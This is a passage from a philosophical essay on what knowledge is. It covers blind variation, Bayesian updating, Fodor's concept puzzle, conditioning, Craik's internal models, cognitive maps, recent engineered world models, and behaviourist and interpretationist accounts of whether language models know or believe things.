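Here *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at once, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand, all on a scale from 0 to 1. An unlikely and useful idea that began as an informed hunch might have *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, which gives a creativity of about 0.41. Someone who applies the quadratic formula knows that it will work, so *v* is 1 and the creativity is zero. When James Watson tried to fit the bases of DNA together, he knew that one of four combinations had to be right, so *v* was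 about 0.25 for each.

Under this definition, every fully creative idea must be blind. Simonton admits that the theory may now look like a tautology, though he maintains that it makes testable predictions. Kronfeldner had already objected that weakening "blind" to mean "unjustified" saves the comparison with evolution but removes most of its power to explain. This objection seems right as a criticism of a theory of creativity. It does less damage to the theory of knowledge, because even a well-guided guess may be wrong, and someone still has to check it.

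Heintz (2018), in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, goes further and doubts that ordinary learning works by blind variation and selection at all. Campbell based his picture of thought largely on famous discoveries. But human brains evolved to deal with everyday needs and dangers, and an animal facing a predator has no time to produce many useless ideas first.

### Where hypotheses come from

Bayes's rule gives one precise version of hypothesis testing. It states how far a piece of evidence should raise or lower the probability of each of several rivals:

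new probability = old probability × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ average probability of the evidence

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and these three biases are initially equally likely. The average probability of heads is then 0.5. After one head, the probability that the bias is 0.8 rises to 0.33 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.53.

| Bias towards heads | Before any toss | After one head | After two heads |
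|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* gives a formula of the same form for natural selection, in which a type's new share of the population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. A hypothesis that predicts badly loses probability to its rivals, just as an unfit type loses its share of the population to fitter types. Popper would have disliked the comparison, since he denied that evidence makes a theory probable. A more practical limitation is that the calculation includes selection but no variation, so if the true bias is 0.65 and that value isn't on the list of hypotheses, more tosses won't add it.

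In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor turned this limitation into a puzzle about concepts. He argued that learning a concept could only mean forming hypotheses and confirming them. For example, an experimenter might show someone cards and say which are "mivs", until the person works out that a card is a miv if and only if it is red and square. But to consider this hypothesis at all, the person must already be able to think of things as red and as square. This is not much of a problem for a concept made of other concepts. But for a concept without parts, such as red, the correct hypothesis would be that something is red if and only if it is red, and only someone who already had the concept could consider it.

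Fodor concluded that nobody learns simple concepts. He also thought that very few words have definitions, so he had to count most everyday concepts as simple, including, notoriously, "carburettor". He allowed that experience might trigger such a concept, but he did not count this as learning because the experience does not serve as evidence for anything.

The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reply that there are other ways to acquire a concept. They start from an idea that Fodor accepted, that a mental symbol can be about porcupines because it depends lawfully on them. A child who sees a porcupine for the first time remembers what it looks like and assumes, as children tend to, that something beneath its appearance makes it the kind of animal it is. From then on, a new symbol in her mind responds to porcupines, and she will stop applying it to a stuffed toy once she finds out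 what the toy is. She has acquired the concept without framing a hypothesis that already contained it. She does need some abilities to start with, such as noticing spines, so the reply doesn't show that nothing is innate. But it removes the reason for thinking that the concept of a porcupine must be innate.

### Learning from surprise

Some learning corrects errors without any explicit hypotheses. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals come to expect one event after another, such as food after a bell:

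change in strength = rate × (target − total prediction)

A cue's strength is how strongly it makes the animal expect the outcome. The target is 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and the total prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. With a learning rate of 0.3, a bell's strength rises from 0 to 0.30 after the first meal. The remaining error is 0.70, so the second meal adds 0.21 and brings the strength to 0.51. The third brings it to 0.66. Each step is smaller than the last because the food is less surprising each time.

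The best-known evidence that surprise matters is Leon Kamin's blocking experiment with rats in the 1960s. Kamin first taught some rats that a noise preceded a shock. He then presented the noise together with a light, again followed by the shock. When he later turned on the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it. Other rats, given the same pairings of noise, light and shock without the earlier training, did fear the light. The light had preceded the shock equally often for both groups, so pairing alone can't explain the difference. The rule does explain it. If the noise has already reached a strength of 0.9, the error is only 0.1, and the light gains 0.03 on its first trial instead of 0.30. Kamin also found that rats did learn about the light if he made the outcome surprising again by changing the shock when he introduced the light.

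Blocking is less reliable than textbooks suggest. In 2016 Maes and colleagues reported fifteen experiments that failed to produce it, even though their procedures closely followed published ones. Blocking also has rival explanations. For instance, the rats may stop paying attention to a light that predicts nothing new.

### Children as theory builders

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that children hold theories about objects, living things and minds, and that they do more than adjust the strengths of associations. On this view, which psychologists call the theory theory, children's theories include unseen causes and generate predictions, and children revise them in response to evidence by the same kinds of process that scientists use.

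Gopnik and her colleagues tested part of this with a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called "blickets", were on top of it. In one condition, block A set off the box by itself, block B did not, and the two together set it off twice. In another, B was on the box alone three times and set it off twice. In both conditions, the music played two of the three times B was on the box. Yet three- and four-year-olds were much less likely to call B a blicket in the first condition, where A could account for all the music.

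A further experiment distinguishes hypothesis testing from the original Rescorla-Wagner rule. Children see A and B set off the box together, and then see A set it off alone. If a third of all blocks are blickets, the probability that B is one rises to 0.6 after the first event under Bayes's rule, and falls back to 0.33 after the second because A's power now explains the music. Under the original Rescorla-Wagner rule, B's strength can't fall on a trial without B. In 2004 David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik reported that four-year-olds behaved more like the Bayesian learner. This is good evidence against the original rule as an account of how these children learn, although other psychologists have modified the rule so that absent cues can lose strength too.

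The experiments support the claim that children keep track of what would explain the evidence, which doesn't require them to be aware of doing so. They are weaker evidence that children are small scientists, because four-year-olds do not write out their theories for others to attack, which Popper considered essential to science.

### Whether gradient descent tests hypotheses

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is a simple case of gradient descent. If the loss is half the squared difference between target and prediction, its slope with respect to the weight of any cue present is minus that difference, so a downhill step of size 0.3 is exactly the rule's correction. The weight from a language model's unit to the output "Okayama" behaves in the same way. If the network already gave the token a probability of 0.99, the weight grows by only an eightieth as much as it would at 0.2. This leads to something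 like blocking, because once one unit predicts the token almost perfectly, another unit active in the same passages gains almost no weight, even if it tracks something more reliable.

This looks a little like Popper's scheme, since the weights imply a prediction, the text shows the error, and training reduces it. But hypothesis testing usually involves proposing something before finding out whether it works, and gradient descent doesn't do that. If a single weight starts at 0 and its target is 1, a learner that worked by trial and selection might try −0.3 and 0.3, find losses of 0.845 and 0.245, and keep 0.3. Gradient descent reaches 0.3 without trying either value, because it calculates from the slope at 0 which way to move. It holds one setting of the weights at a time and never compares it with another.

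Simonton's list of processes that can generate blind variations includes hill-climbing, a search that keeps moving to a better point nearby. Gradient descent is the same kind of search, except that it minimizes a quantity instead of maximizing it, so there is some reason to call it blind too. The slope shows which small change would reduce the loss on the examples just seen, but it can't guarantee that the network will do better on new ones. To that extent the step is unjustified, in Kronfeldner's terms, but it is clearly directed, since the measure used to judge the network also determines how the network changes. In its basic form, gradient descent also keeps every step, whether or not it helped. Later steps may undo a bad one, but nothing selects among them. Gradient descent therefore seems better described as error correction than as hypothesis testing.

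This matters for Fodor's puzzle because training can produce states that the network could not have expressed beforehand. A new network has no state for pandas or for Okayama with which to frame a hypothesis about either, and training can give it one. In one sense every possible result of training is there from the start, since the network's design fixes what its weights could ever compute. But the weights change in response to evidence, in proportion to the error, and the result can carry over to examples that the network has never seen. Fodor might still call this mere causation and not learning, but then his argument shows only that one kind of learning has limits.

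Other parts of a network's development fit Campbell's three requirements much better. Engineers often train several networks with different settings and keep the one that performs best on held-out data. In reinforcement learning, the network's many answers to a problem provide the variation, the scores determine which ones are reinforced, and the updated weights retain the changes. Pretraining guides these guesses, much as Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry guided his, but the network still has to produce an answer before it can be scored.

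A system can also test hypotheses after training, whatever the training method. A chatbot that writes a program, reads the error message and tries a different repair follows a small version of Popper's scheme without any change to its weights. How well AI systems do this when they must decide what to test is an empirical question.

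## Knowledge as an internal model of the world

A chatbot can test its guesses about a program by running it and reading the error message, because a failed run does almost no harm, but a bridge builder can't safely find out whether a bridge will carry a train by sending one across. The psychologist Kenneth Craik thought that people solve this problem by carrying a model of the world in their heads, and many cognitive scientists now think knowledge consists largely of such models.

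Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, divided reasoning into three steps. The thinker translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, derives new symbols from them, and translates the result back. The last step may be an action, such as building to a design, or just noticing that a predicted event has happened.

Machines already did this in Craik's day. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum followed the height of the water at a given port:

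height at time *t* = average level + A₁ cos(ω₁*t* + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂*t* + φ₂) + …

One term represents the moon's main effect, which has a cycle of about 12.42 hours, and another represents the sun's, which has a cycle of 12 hours. The two cycles align about every 14.8 days, so the machine produces the high spring tides at the right intervals even without a pulley for a fortnightly cycle. Craik called the machine a model, though it looks nothing like the sea, because it has a similar "relation-structure" to the tides, by which he meant that it works in the same way in the respects under consideration.

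Such a model is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the original. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary*, for example, tested a small hull in a tank. Craik proposed that an animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions can try out several actions in the model, pick the best, and react to a danger before it arrives. Because the model covers the animal's actions, it has to be a transition model and not just a record of how things are now. Craik also expected every model to break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates, and he admitted that the physiological evidence for his hypothesis was scanty.

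### Tolman's rats

Some of the best-known behavioural evidence came from the psychologist Edward Tolman. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points. The first group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors. The second never found food and improved only a little. The third found no food for ten days and wandered much as the second did, then found food on the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, the third group made about as few errors as the first.

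The third group must have learned something about the maze before there was any food to reward them, and they used it once they had a reason to. That is hard to explain if learning consists only of rewards strengthening movements, as in Dretske's example of the rat and the bar. But the rats may have learned only a chain of expectations, such as that a left turn at this corner leads to that one. This would be a simple transition model, without the overall layout that a map provides.

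In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested whether rats learn the layout of a room. They trained rats to cross a round table and follow a path with several turns to a food box, then blocked the path and opened eighteen new ones that fanned out from the table. More than a third of the rats chose the path that ended a few inches from where the entrance to the food box had been, more than chose any other. Tolman concluded that they had a broad map of the room, and he made the term "cognitive map" famous two years later. But there had been a lamp near the food, so the rats could have been heading for that, and later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. An animal can also take a shortcut without a map by keeping a running total of how far it has moved in each direction, as desert ants do on the way home. That total gives the way back to one place but doesn't include how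 other places relate to each other.

Brain recordings provide stronger evidence of an internal model than the maze experiments did. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found in 2013 that when a rat pauses, these cells often fire in a rapid sequence that traces the path it is about to take to a remembered goal. This looks very much like trying out a route on a small-scale model. The sequence might still be a by-product of a choice the rat makes in some other way, but Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues had shown in 2012 that interrupting the bursts of activity in which such sequences occur made rats worse at a task where the correct turn depended on the previous trip.

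### What it takes to preserve structure

Craik's "relation-structure" has a more exact successor. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King treat a representation as a functioning homomorphism. A homomorphism is a mapping from one system to another that carries the structure across. If *m*(*x*) is the symbol for *x*, ∘ is a way of combining things in the world and ∗ is a way of combining symbols, the mapping preserves structure when

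*m*(*x* ∘ *y*) = *m*(*x*) ∗ *m*(*y*)

In words, combining two things and then finding the symbol for the result gives the same symbol as combining their symbols. The mapping is "functioning" if the system uses operations on the symbols to fit its behaviour to the things they represent.

A route planner for an invented town shows how this works. Let *x* and *y* be journeys, and let *x* ∘ *y* mean making one after the other. The symbol for a journey is a pair of numbers, metres east and metres north, and the planner combines symbols by adding them. The user enters the first three rows of this table.

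| Journey | Metres east | Metres north | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station to museum | 1,200 | 0 | User |
| Museum to garden | 0 | 500 | User |
| Station to hotel | 400 | −100 | User |
| Station to garden | 1,200 | 500 | First row plus second |
| Hotel to garden | 800 | 600 | Fourth row minus third |

By Pythagoras's theorem, the garden is 1,300 metres from the station in a straight line and 1,000 metres from the hotel. The planner was given neither distance. Four places allow twelve journeys, counting each direction separately, so the planner can derive nine more from the three facts it was given. With a hundred places, 99 suitable facts would be enough to derive all 9,900 journeys. A guidebook that prints only three routes leaves a reader who starts from the hotel to work out the route.

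A mistake in the model also affects every route that depends on it. If the user had typed that the hotel was 400 metres west of the station, every route to or from the hotel would be wrong by the same 800 metres. Experimenters can look for matching errors like these, since a system that stored each route separately would be unlikely to make them.

A model needs to mirror only some of the world's relations, and which ones it mirrors determines what can be derived from it. The planner's model has distances and directions but no colours or building heights. It also leaves out where the bridges are, so the planner will send someone through a river. A metro map preserves which stations are connected and in what order but distorts the distances, so a passenger can count the stops to the museum but can't work out how long it would take to walk.

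### Resemblance is cheap

We can also match four teaspoons in a drawer with the four places, and then define a relation that holds between two spoons exactly when the first spoon's place is north of the second's. Under this relation, the spoons match the north-south order of the places exactly, but nobody would say that the drawer represents the town. The mathematician Max Newman made the general point against Bertrand Russell in 1928, arguing that someone who is told only that some relation among a set of things has a certain structure learns little more than how many things there are.

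Gallistel and King exclude the spoons by requiring the mapping to function. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, sets three conditions for this. The system's own processing must be sensitive to the relation among its internal states. The relation in the world must matter to the system's tasks, which are, roughly, outcomes it reliably produces because evolution, learning or its own survival has favoured them. Finally, the match between the two relations must help to explain how the system succeeds. In the rat's hippocampus, the relevant internal relation is the tendency of one place cell to activate another, which corresponds to the nearness of places. If the rat chooses routes by running through sequences of these activations, it exploits the match.

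Honeybees show how a real correspondence can go unused. A returning forager's dance indicates the direction and distance of flowers, so the dances in a hive together mirror the layout of the flower patches. But a bee that follows one dance and flies out uses only that dance. If no bee compares dances to work out the way from one patch to another, each dance represents its own patch, but the hive has no map in Shea's sense. A route planner that stores the right coordinates but answers every question from a separate list of routes also has no map in this sense.

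Shea's condition answers Newman's objection, but it may still let in too much. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that even plants have structural representations. A plant's internal clock, for example, goes through a series of chemical states that mirrors the cycle of day and night, and the plant uses it to prepare for dawn. Morgan was replying to the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks whether the things scientists call representations do a job that deserves the name. Ramsey thinks that a state which merely responds to something, as Dretske's indicators do, is only a trigger, whereas an internal model stands in for the thing modelled. Morgan finds no difference between the two once both are properly defined. A thermometer, for example, responds to temperature, but the heights of its liquid also mirror the order of the temperatures.

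Morgan suggests that people see a difference because they are thinking of mental models, which an animal can use when the thing itself is absent, as in memory and imagination. Knowledge, too, seems to require a model that can be used in this way. The plant's clock follows a single course, and the plant can't use it to find out what would happen if dawn came late. Craik's animal can run its model several ways before acting, and Tolman's third group of rats could use what they had learned for a purpose that arose only later.

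Other critics think the match itself doesn't matter. In *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, Renne Pesonen, a philosopher of cognitive science, starts from scientific models, many of which are literally false. Equations for predator and prey numbers leave out most of what happens to real animals, and adding the missing detail might make them less useful for understanding. Pesonen concludes that basically anything can represent anything if it is adequate for its user's purpose. On this view, something is a model because its user can draw conclusions about the target by studying the model instead of the target.

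One reply is that a model's adequacy needs an explanation. The tide predictor is useful to a harbour master because its oscillations combine as the tides do. If its wheels turned at the wrong rates, it would be no use to him, even if he trusted it. An account of mental models also can't rely on a user who interprets them, since that user would need a mind with models of its own. Pesonen doesn't require such a user, because mental models can be useful by supporting action and learning. But this brings the pragmatic account quite close to Shea's, which already ties representation to the system's tasks. The two accounts still differ on whether a match in structure must always be part of the explanation.

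False models raise a difficulty for the claim that knowledge *is* a model, because knowledge has to be true. Someone who has studied a metro map may know that the museum is two stops after the station, but she doesn't know that the line runs straight, because it is straight only on the map. So it seems better to count particular conclusions as knowledge, rather than the whole model, when the model supports them and matches the world in the relevant respects.

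### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul apply this idea to language models and distinguish two ways of knowing a true proposition. A system has instrumental knowledge of the proposition through a set of abilities, such as giving relevant and mostly true answers to a wide range of questions. It has worldly knowledge only if the proposition is about real things and processes, and the system uses its world model to grasp it. They use "world model" to mean a structure-preserving representation that captures, at an abstract level, what causes what.

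People know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball, presumably because they can imagine both. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which was easier, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly answered eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. Anyone who answered the first question by picturing the objects should also have got the second right, because the shapes are the same. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works for common wordings and fails for rare ones. Twenty answers from a model that is now long out of date are weak evidence about language models in general, but the method is good because it changes the words and keeps the physics the same.

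One argument that predicting text could produce a world model is that a network has too few weights to memorise its training text and must therefore compress it. A table of a thousand positions of a thrown ball takes up far less space as an equation with a starting speed and angle. Similarly, a network might best compress what people write about falling objects by capturing how objects fall. But there are many ways to compress a text, and in 2023 Yildirim and Paul called it a leap of faith to suppose that language models compress it this way. The evidence from ordinary language was weak at the time. In one study of colour words, distances inside a model had a correlation of only about 0.2 with distances in human colour perception, even though people write a great deal about colour and its structure is simple.

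They expect a compromise, because world models take a lot of computation to run. A rough simulation is enough to tell whether spilt water will flow left or right, while predicting its exact path takes a much finer one. People also simplify. In work by Mark Ho and colleagues, people planning a route through a maze seem to represent only some of the walls, mainly those that affect the route. A language model might similarly contain as much of a world model as was worth running to answer its training questions, which would make worldly knowledge a matter of degree.

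Much of what people know doesn't seem to involve any simulation, which is a problem for the distinction. Most people who know that Elizabeth I died in 1603 read it or heard it from a teacher, and picturing the event would not help them work out the date. Yildirim and Paul say only that worldly knowledge includes much of our ordinary knowledge, so they can allow for such cases. But if people can know a date without modelling anything, a chatbot's failure to model anything when it states the date is no reason to deny that it knows the date as people do. The distinction works best for questions about space, physical processes and other people's minds, where a model would let someone answer new questions.

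Paul has since set out a taxonomy of knowers that runs from the roundworm *C. elegans* to language models. The worm has 302 neurons and finds food partly by turning more often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is falling, a strategy that works in many surroundings without a map. On Yildirim and Paul's definitions, the worm would have an ability without worldly knowledge, and it can't state propositions either. A language model states propositions very well but may have no more of a map than the worm does. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject even the more modest claim that language models have instrumental knowledge, arguing that a language model is a model and not an agent.

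### World models that engineers build in

Whether language models have world models is open to dispute because nobody designed them to, but some other systems are built with one. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) calls a world model explicit when a separate component predicts what will happen next, and implicit when any such predictions are spread through a network trained for something else. An explicit model keeps how the world works separate from the agent's goal, so engineers can change the goal without teaching the agent the physics again.

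LeWorldModel is a small and unusually clear example. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained it on recorded video frames together with the actions taken between them, with no rewards and no description of any task. One of its test environments is Push-T, in which an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position on a flat surface. The system has two parts. An encoder turns the frame *o*ₜ into a short list of numbers, *z*ₜ, called an embedding. A predictor takes the embedding and an action *a*ₜ, along with a few earlier steps, and estimates the next embedding:

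*z*ₜ = encoder(*o*ₜ)

*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = predictor(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Training adjusts both parts to reduce

loss = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ × (departure of the embeddings from a bell-shaped spread)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the one the encoder produces from the actual next frame. If this were the only term, the encoder could bring the loss to zero by giving every frame the same embedding, which the predictor would always get right. The system would then have learned nothing about blocks, a failure engineers call collapse. The second term prevents this by pushing the embeddings to spread out evenly in all directions. To measure the spread, the program projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a bell curve. The weight λ is normally 0.1.

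The system receives a picture of the goal and encodes it. A planner then generates random sequences of actions, and the predictor computes where each would lead, feeding each predicted embedding back in to get the next. Suppose for simplicity that embeddings have two numbers and the goal's is (0.9, 0.6). A plan that ends at (0.6, 0.2) has a squared distance of 0.25 from the goal, and one that ends at (0.8, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.02, so the second is better. The planner keeps the best sequences, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats. The system carries out only the first few actions before observing again and making a new plan, because small errors build up over a long prediction.

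These are Craik's three steps, with the encoder translating into symbols, the predictor working on them, and the robot's movements translating back. Unlike gradient descent, the planner generates variants, tests them and keeps the best, so it fits Campbell's description of a substitute selector almost exactly. The feedback in training also differs from a language model's, because the next frame shows what happened to the block, whereas the next word in a text shows only what somebody wrote.

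LeWorldModel has about 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. On Push-T it succeeded 18% more often than the closest earlier system of its type, and it planned up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained image models. Maes and colleagues could also use probes to read physical quantities from the embeddings, and the model's prediction error rose when they showed it physically impossible events. By Shea's standard, the success at planning is the more important result. The planner relies on distances between embeddings. The training loss doesn't guarantee that a smaller distance means a scene closer to the goal, but the planner would fail if this weren't usually true.

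LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. JEPAs predict embeddings rather than reconstruct the scene, which saves a lot of computation. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot-control version of Meta's V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a system that generates images of the future takes about four minutes. Larger and more elaborate versions appeared in October 2026. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales the predictor to billions of weights and trains it on data from several kinds of robot, while *LeWAM* (2026) trains a policy alongside the model, so that the policy proposes promising actions and the model predicts their outcomes.

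The Dreamer systems instead use a world model to train a policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned how the video game Minecraft works mostly from videos with no record of the players' actions, plus a small amount of data that included them. It then practised inside its own model by reinforcement learning, and became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game without playing it during training. Once such a system is trained, its policy can act without the world model, so engineers could delete the model without changing what the agent does. If knowledge is an internal model, it is unclear whether the agent would still have knowledge after the deletion. It could no longer use the deleted model to work out how to pursue a new goal, but its policy may have come to contain a model of its own.

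Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* is a model without an agent. It generates realistic scenes from text or pictures that a user can move through and change in real time. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie 4 has to predict what each of the user's actions will bring into view, so it has a transition model in some form. But the user decides where to go and what to conclude from the result. In this respect it resembles Kelvin's machine, which predicted the tides for harbour masters but did not act on the predictions itself.

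## Knowledge as ability and as a pattern in behaviour

The roundworm *C. elegans* can find food without a map of its surroundings. On the view that knowing is being able to do things, the worm still knows how to find food. An agent's inner workings matter on this view only insofar as they affect what it does or would do.

### Ryle on getting things right

Gilbert Ryle gave the view its classic form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). One of his examples is a marksman who hits the bull's-eye. A single hit might be luck, so an onlooker who wants to know whether the man can shoot watches how he shoots when the wind strengthens or the target moves, whether his shots get closer after a miss, and what advice he gives his neighbour. Ryle thought that the skill consists in being able to do all this, and that there is no need to look for a hidden inner event behind it. He thought of the brittleness of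 glass in the same way, as just the fact that glass breaks easily.

He treated attitudes to facts similarly. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so when asked and draw conclusions from it, but also skate warily and warn other people. Ryle called "believe" a word for a tendency and "know" a word for a capacity to get things right.

By this standard, the garden chatbot knows the way to Koraku-en to the extent that it can give directions from the hotel as well as the station, find a mistake in someone else's directions, and suggest another route when a bridge is closed. If it could only repeat the leaflet's route, it would have what Ryle called a habit, in which each performance copies the one before. Ryle also expected skilled people to keep learning from their own performances. A chatbot with fixed weights does this only within a conversation.

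In the 1950s, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach found a flaw in analyses of this kind. A man who believes that the ice is thin will skate warily only if he wants to stay dry. If he wants to fall in and be rescued, he may head for the middle of the pond. How someone acts on a belief depends on what else he believes and wants, so no belief determines a set of actions on its own.

### Beliefs and desires as a package

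Interpretationists accept this point and attribute beliefs and desires together. Stalnaker defines each in terms of the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. Suppose a traveller turns left out of Okayama Station. She may want to see the garden and believe it is to the left, or want to avoid it and believe it is to the right. If she then asks a passer-by when the garden closes, the second explanation becomes less plausible. Each new action rules out more combinations, if we assume she is reasonably rational.

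Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, pointed out that we could predict a chess computer's next move by calculating what every part of the circuit will do or by studying the program. It is usually much quicker to treat the computer as a player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and to look for its best move. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of. Other philosophers suspect that such descriptions depend on the observer, but Dennett considered the beliefs and desires real. He argued that a Martian who predicted a stockbroker's every movement from physics would still miss something if it failed to see that phoning in an order and typing one are two ways of buying the same shares.

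This gives an account of belief first. To count as knowledge, the beliefs would also have to be true, and not by luck.

### Whether language models have stable aims

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein apply interpretationism and its rivals to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (published 2026). They note that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by a combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they examine the two separately.

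They collect five conditions for representation from competing theories and argue that language models meet them all. The first is that internal states carry information about the world, which researchers test with probes. The second is that those states affect what the model does. For instance, after the words "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If an experimenter changes the state that seems to encode the plural, and "apple" then becomes more likely, the model was using that state.

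The third condition is that the states take part in something like ordinary reasoning. In a 2023 experiment, Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about objects, such as a bundle of thick cloth tied to a stick, and asked whether each was a particular kind of thing, such as a mop. They varied the object's physical structure, how it was used and what its maker intended it for. GPT-4's judgements, like people's, depended more on structure and use than on the maker's intention.

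The fourth condition is that relations among the states mirror relations in the world. Roma Patel and Pavlick prompted GPT-3 with grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with the 1's position. Even when the examples covered only northerly and easterly positions, the model could label southerly and westerly ones. The last condition is a history of selection, which Goldstein and Levinstein think training provides.

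The evidence for the five conditions is uneven. The experiments with mops and grids tested the models' outputs, not their internals, and Musker and Pavlick hesitated to conclude that GPT-4 had a causal model of mops. But the case does not depend on those two experiments, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They add that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them.

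They are less sure about dispositions to act. One worry is that a language model only produces text. They reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite behaviour in economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, refuses, neither gets anything. A version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the responder. The model may have had some grasp of the other player's position, or it may only have been swayed by earlier text in the conversation.

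Coding agents are a better example. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe them as wanting the program to work and believing that the fault is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons to be cautious about this description. A user sets the agent's goal, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of competing influences, including its pretraining, later training and instructions. The first two seem less serious, because employees also work towards goals that others set, and engineers can give an agent a file of notes to carry between sessions. But if the third is right, there may be no single set of desires that explains the agent's behaviour.

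For the same reason, they think instability may be the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This partly explains the differences between conversations, but interpretationists can't use it too freely, because if every rewording created a new agent, any erratic system would count as many consistent ones. The other reply is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that what the model says differs from what it believes. This would let interpretationists keep attributing beliefs to the model, but its words would be poor evidence of them. A direct test is whether attributing one belief to a model predicts many of its choices.

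Goldstein and Levinstein think the case that models have beliefs is easier to make under representationalism, which defines a belief as an internal representation with the right role, than under interpretationism. Researchers have limited evidence about how models behave but can inspect everything inside them. Even so, a representation that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not have the role of a belief under either theory. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs.

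### Taking the answers at face value

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think this approach starts in the wrong place. They begin with the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. When asked for the capital of France, it gives the right answer, and when corrected about who wrote a book, it acknowledges the correction and revises its reply. They argue that whatever reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that whatever knows something believes it. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

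They do not claim that these links are true by definition. An action is strong evidence of an intention, and only strong contrary evidence could show that there wasn't one. Radford's Albert, who gets the date of the queen's death right while thinking he is guessing, may be an exception to the link from knowledge to belief.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that poor performance doesn't show the absence of a mind. Children have minds even though they invent things and give irrelevant answers, and aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that humans have no minds because humans can't recall what happened 742 days ago. This is a fair reply to someone who cites a chatbot's blunders as proof that it has no mind. It doesn't help much in deciding whether a system knows a particular thing, because a child who says that six sevens are forty-eight has a mind but doesn't know what six sevens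 are.

Their first premise is harder to assess because it depends on what "answers" means. If it means only that the right words appear on the screen, everyone can observe it, but the link to knowledge is doubtful. If it means telling someone something that one takes to be true, the link is much more secure, but it is less obvious that anyone has observed ChatGPT doing so. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to see them as human. If so, those judgements are a less reliable starting point than Cappelen and Dever suppose.

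### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary machine that replies sensibly without being intelligent. Because English has a finite number of words, two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing every one in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the user's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would always have a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes was thought of by a programmer.

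Block argues against the claim that a capacity to respond sensibly to whatever the other party says is *sufficient* for intelligence. He can accept that sensible replies are normally good evidence of intelligence. He also allows that Martians who process information quite differently from people could be intelligent, since he rules out one kind of inner process without requiring any particular kind.

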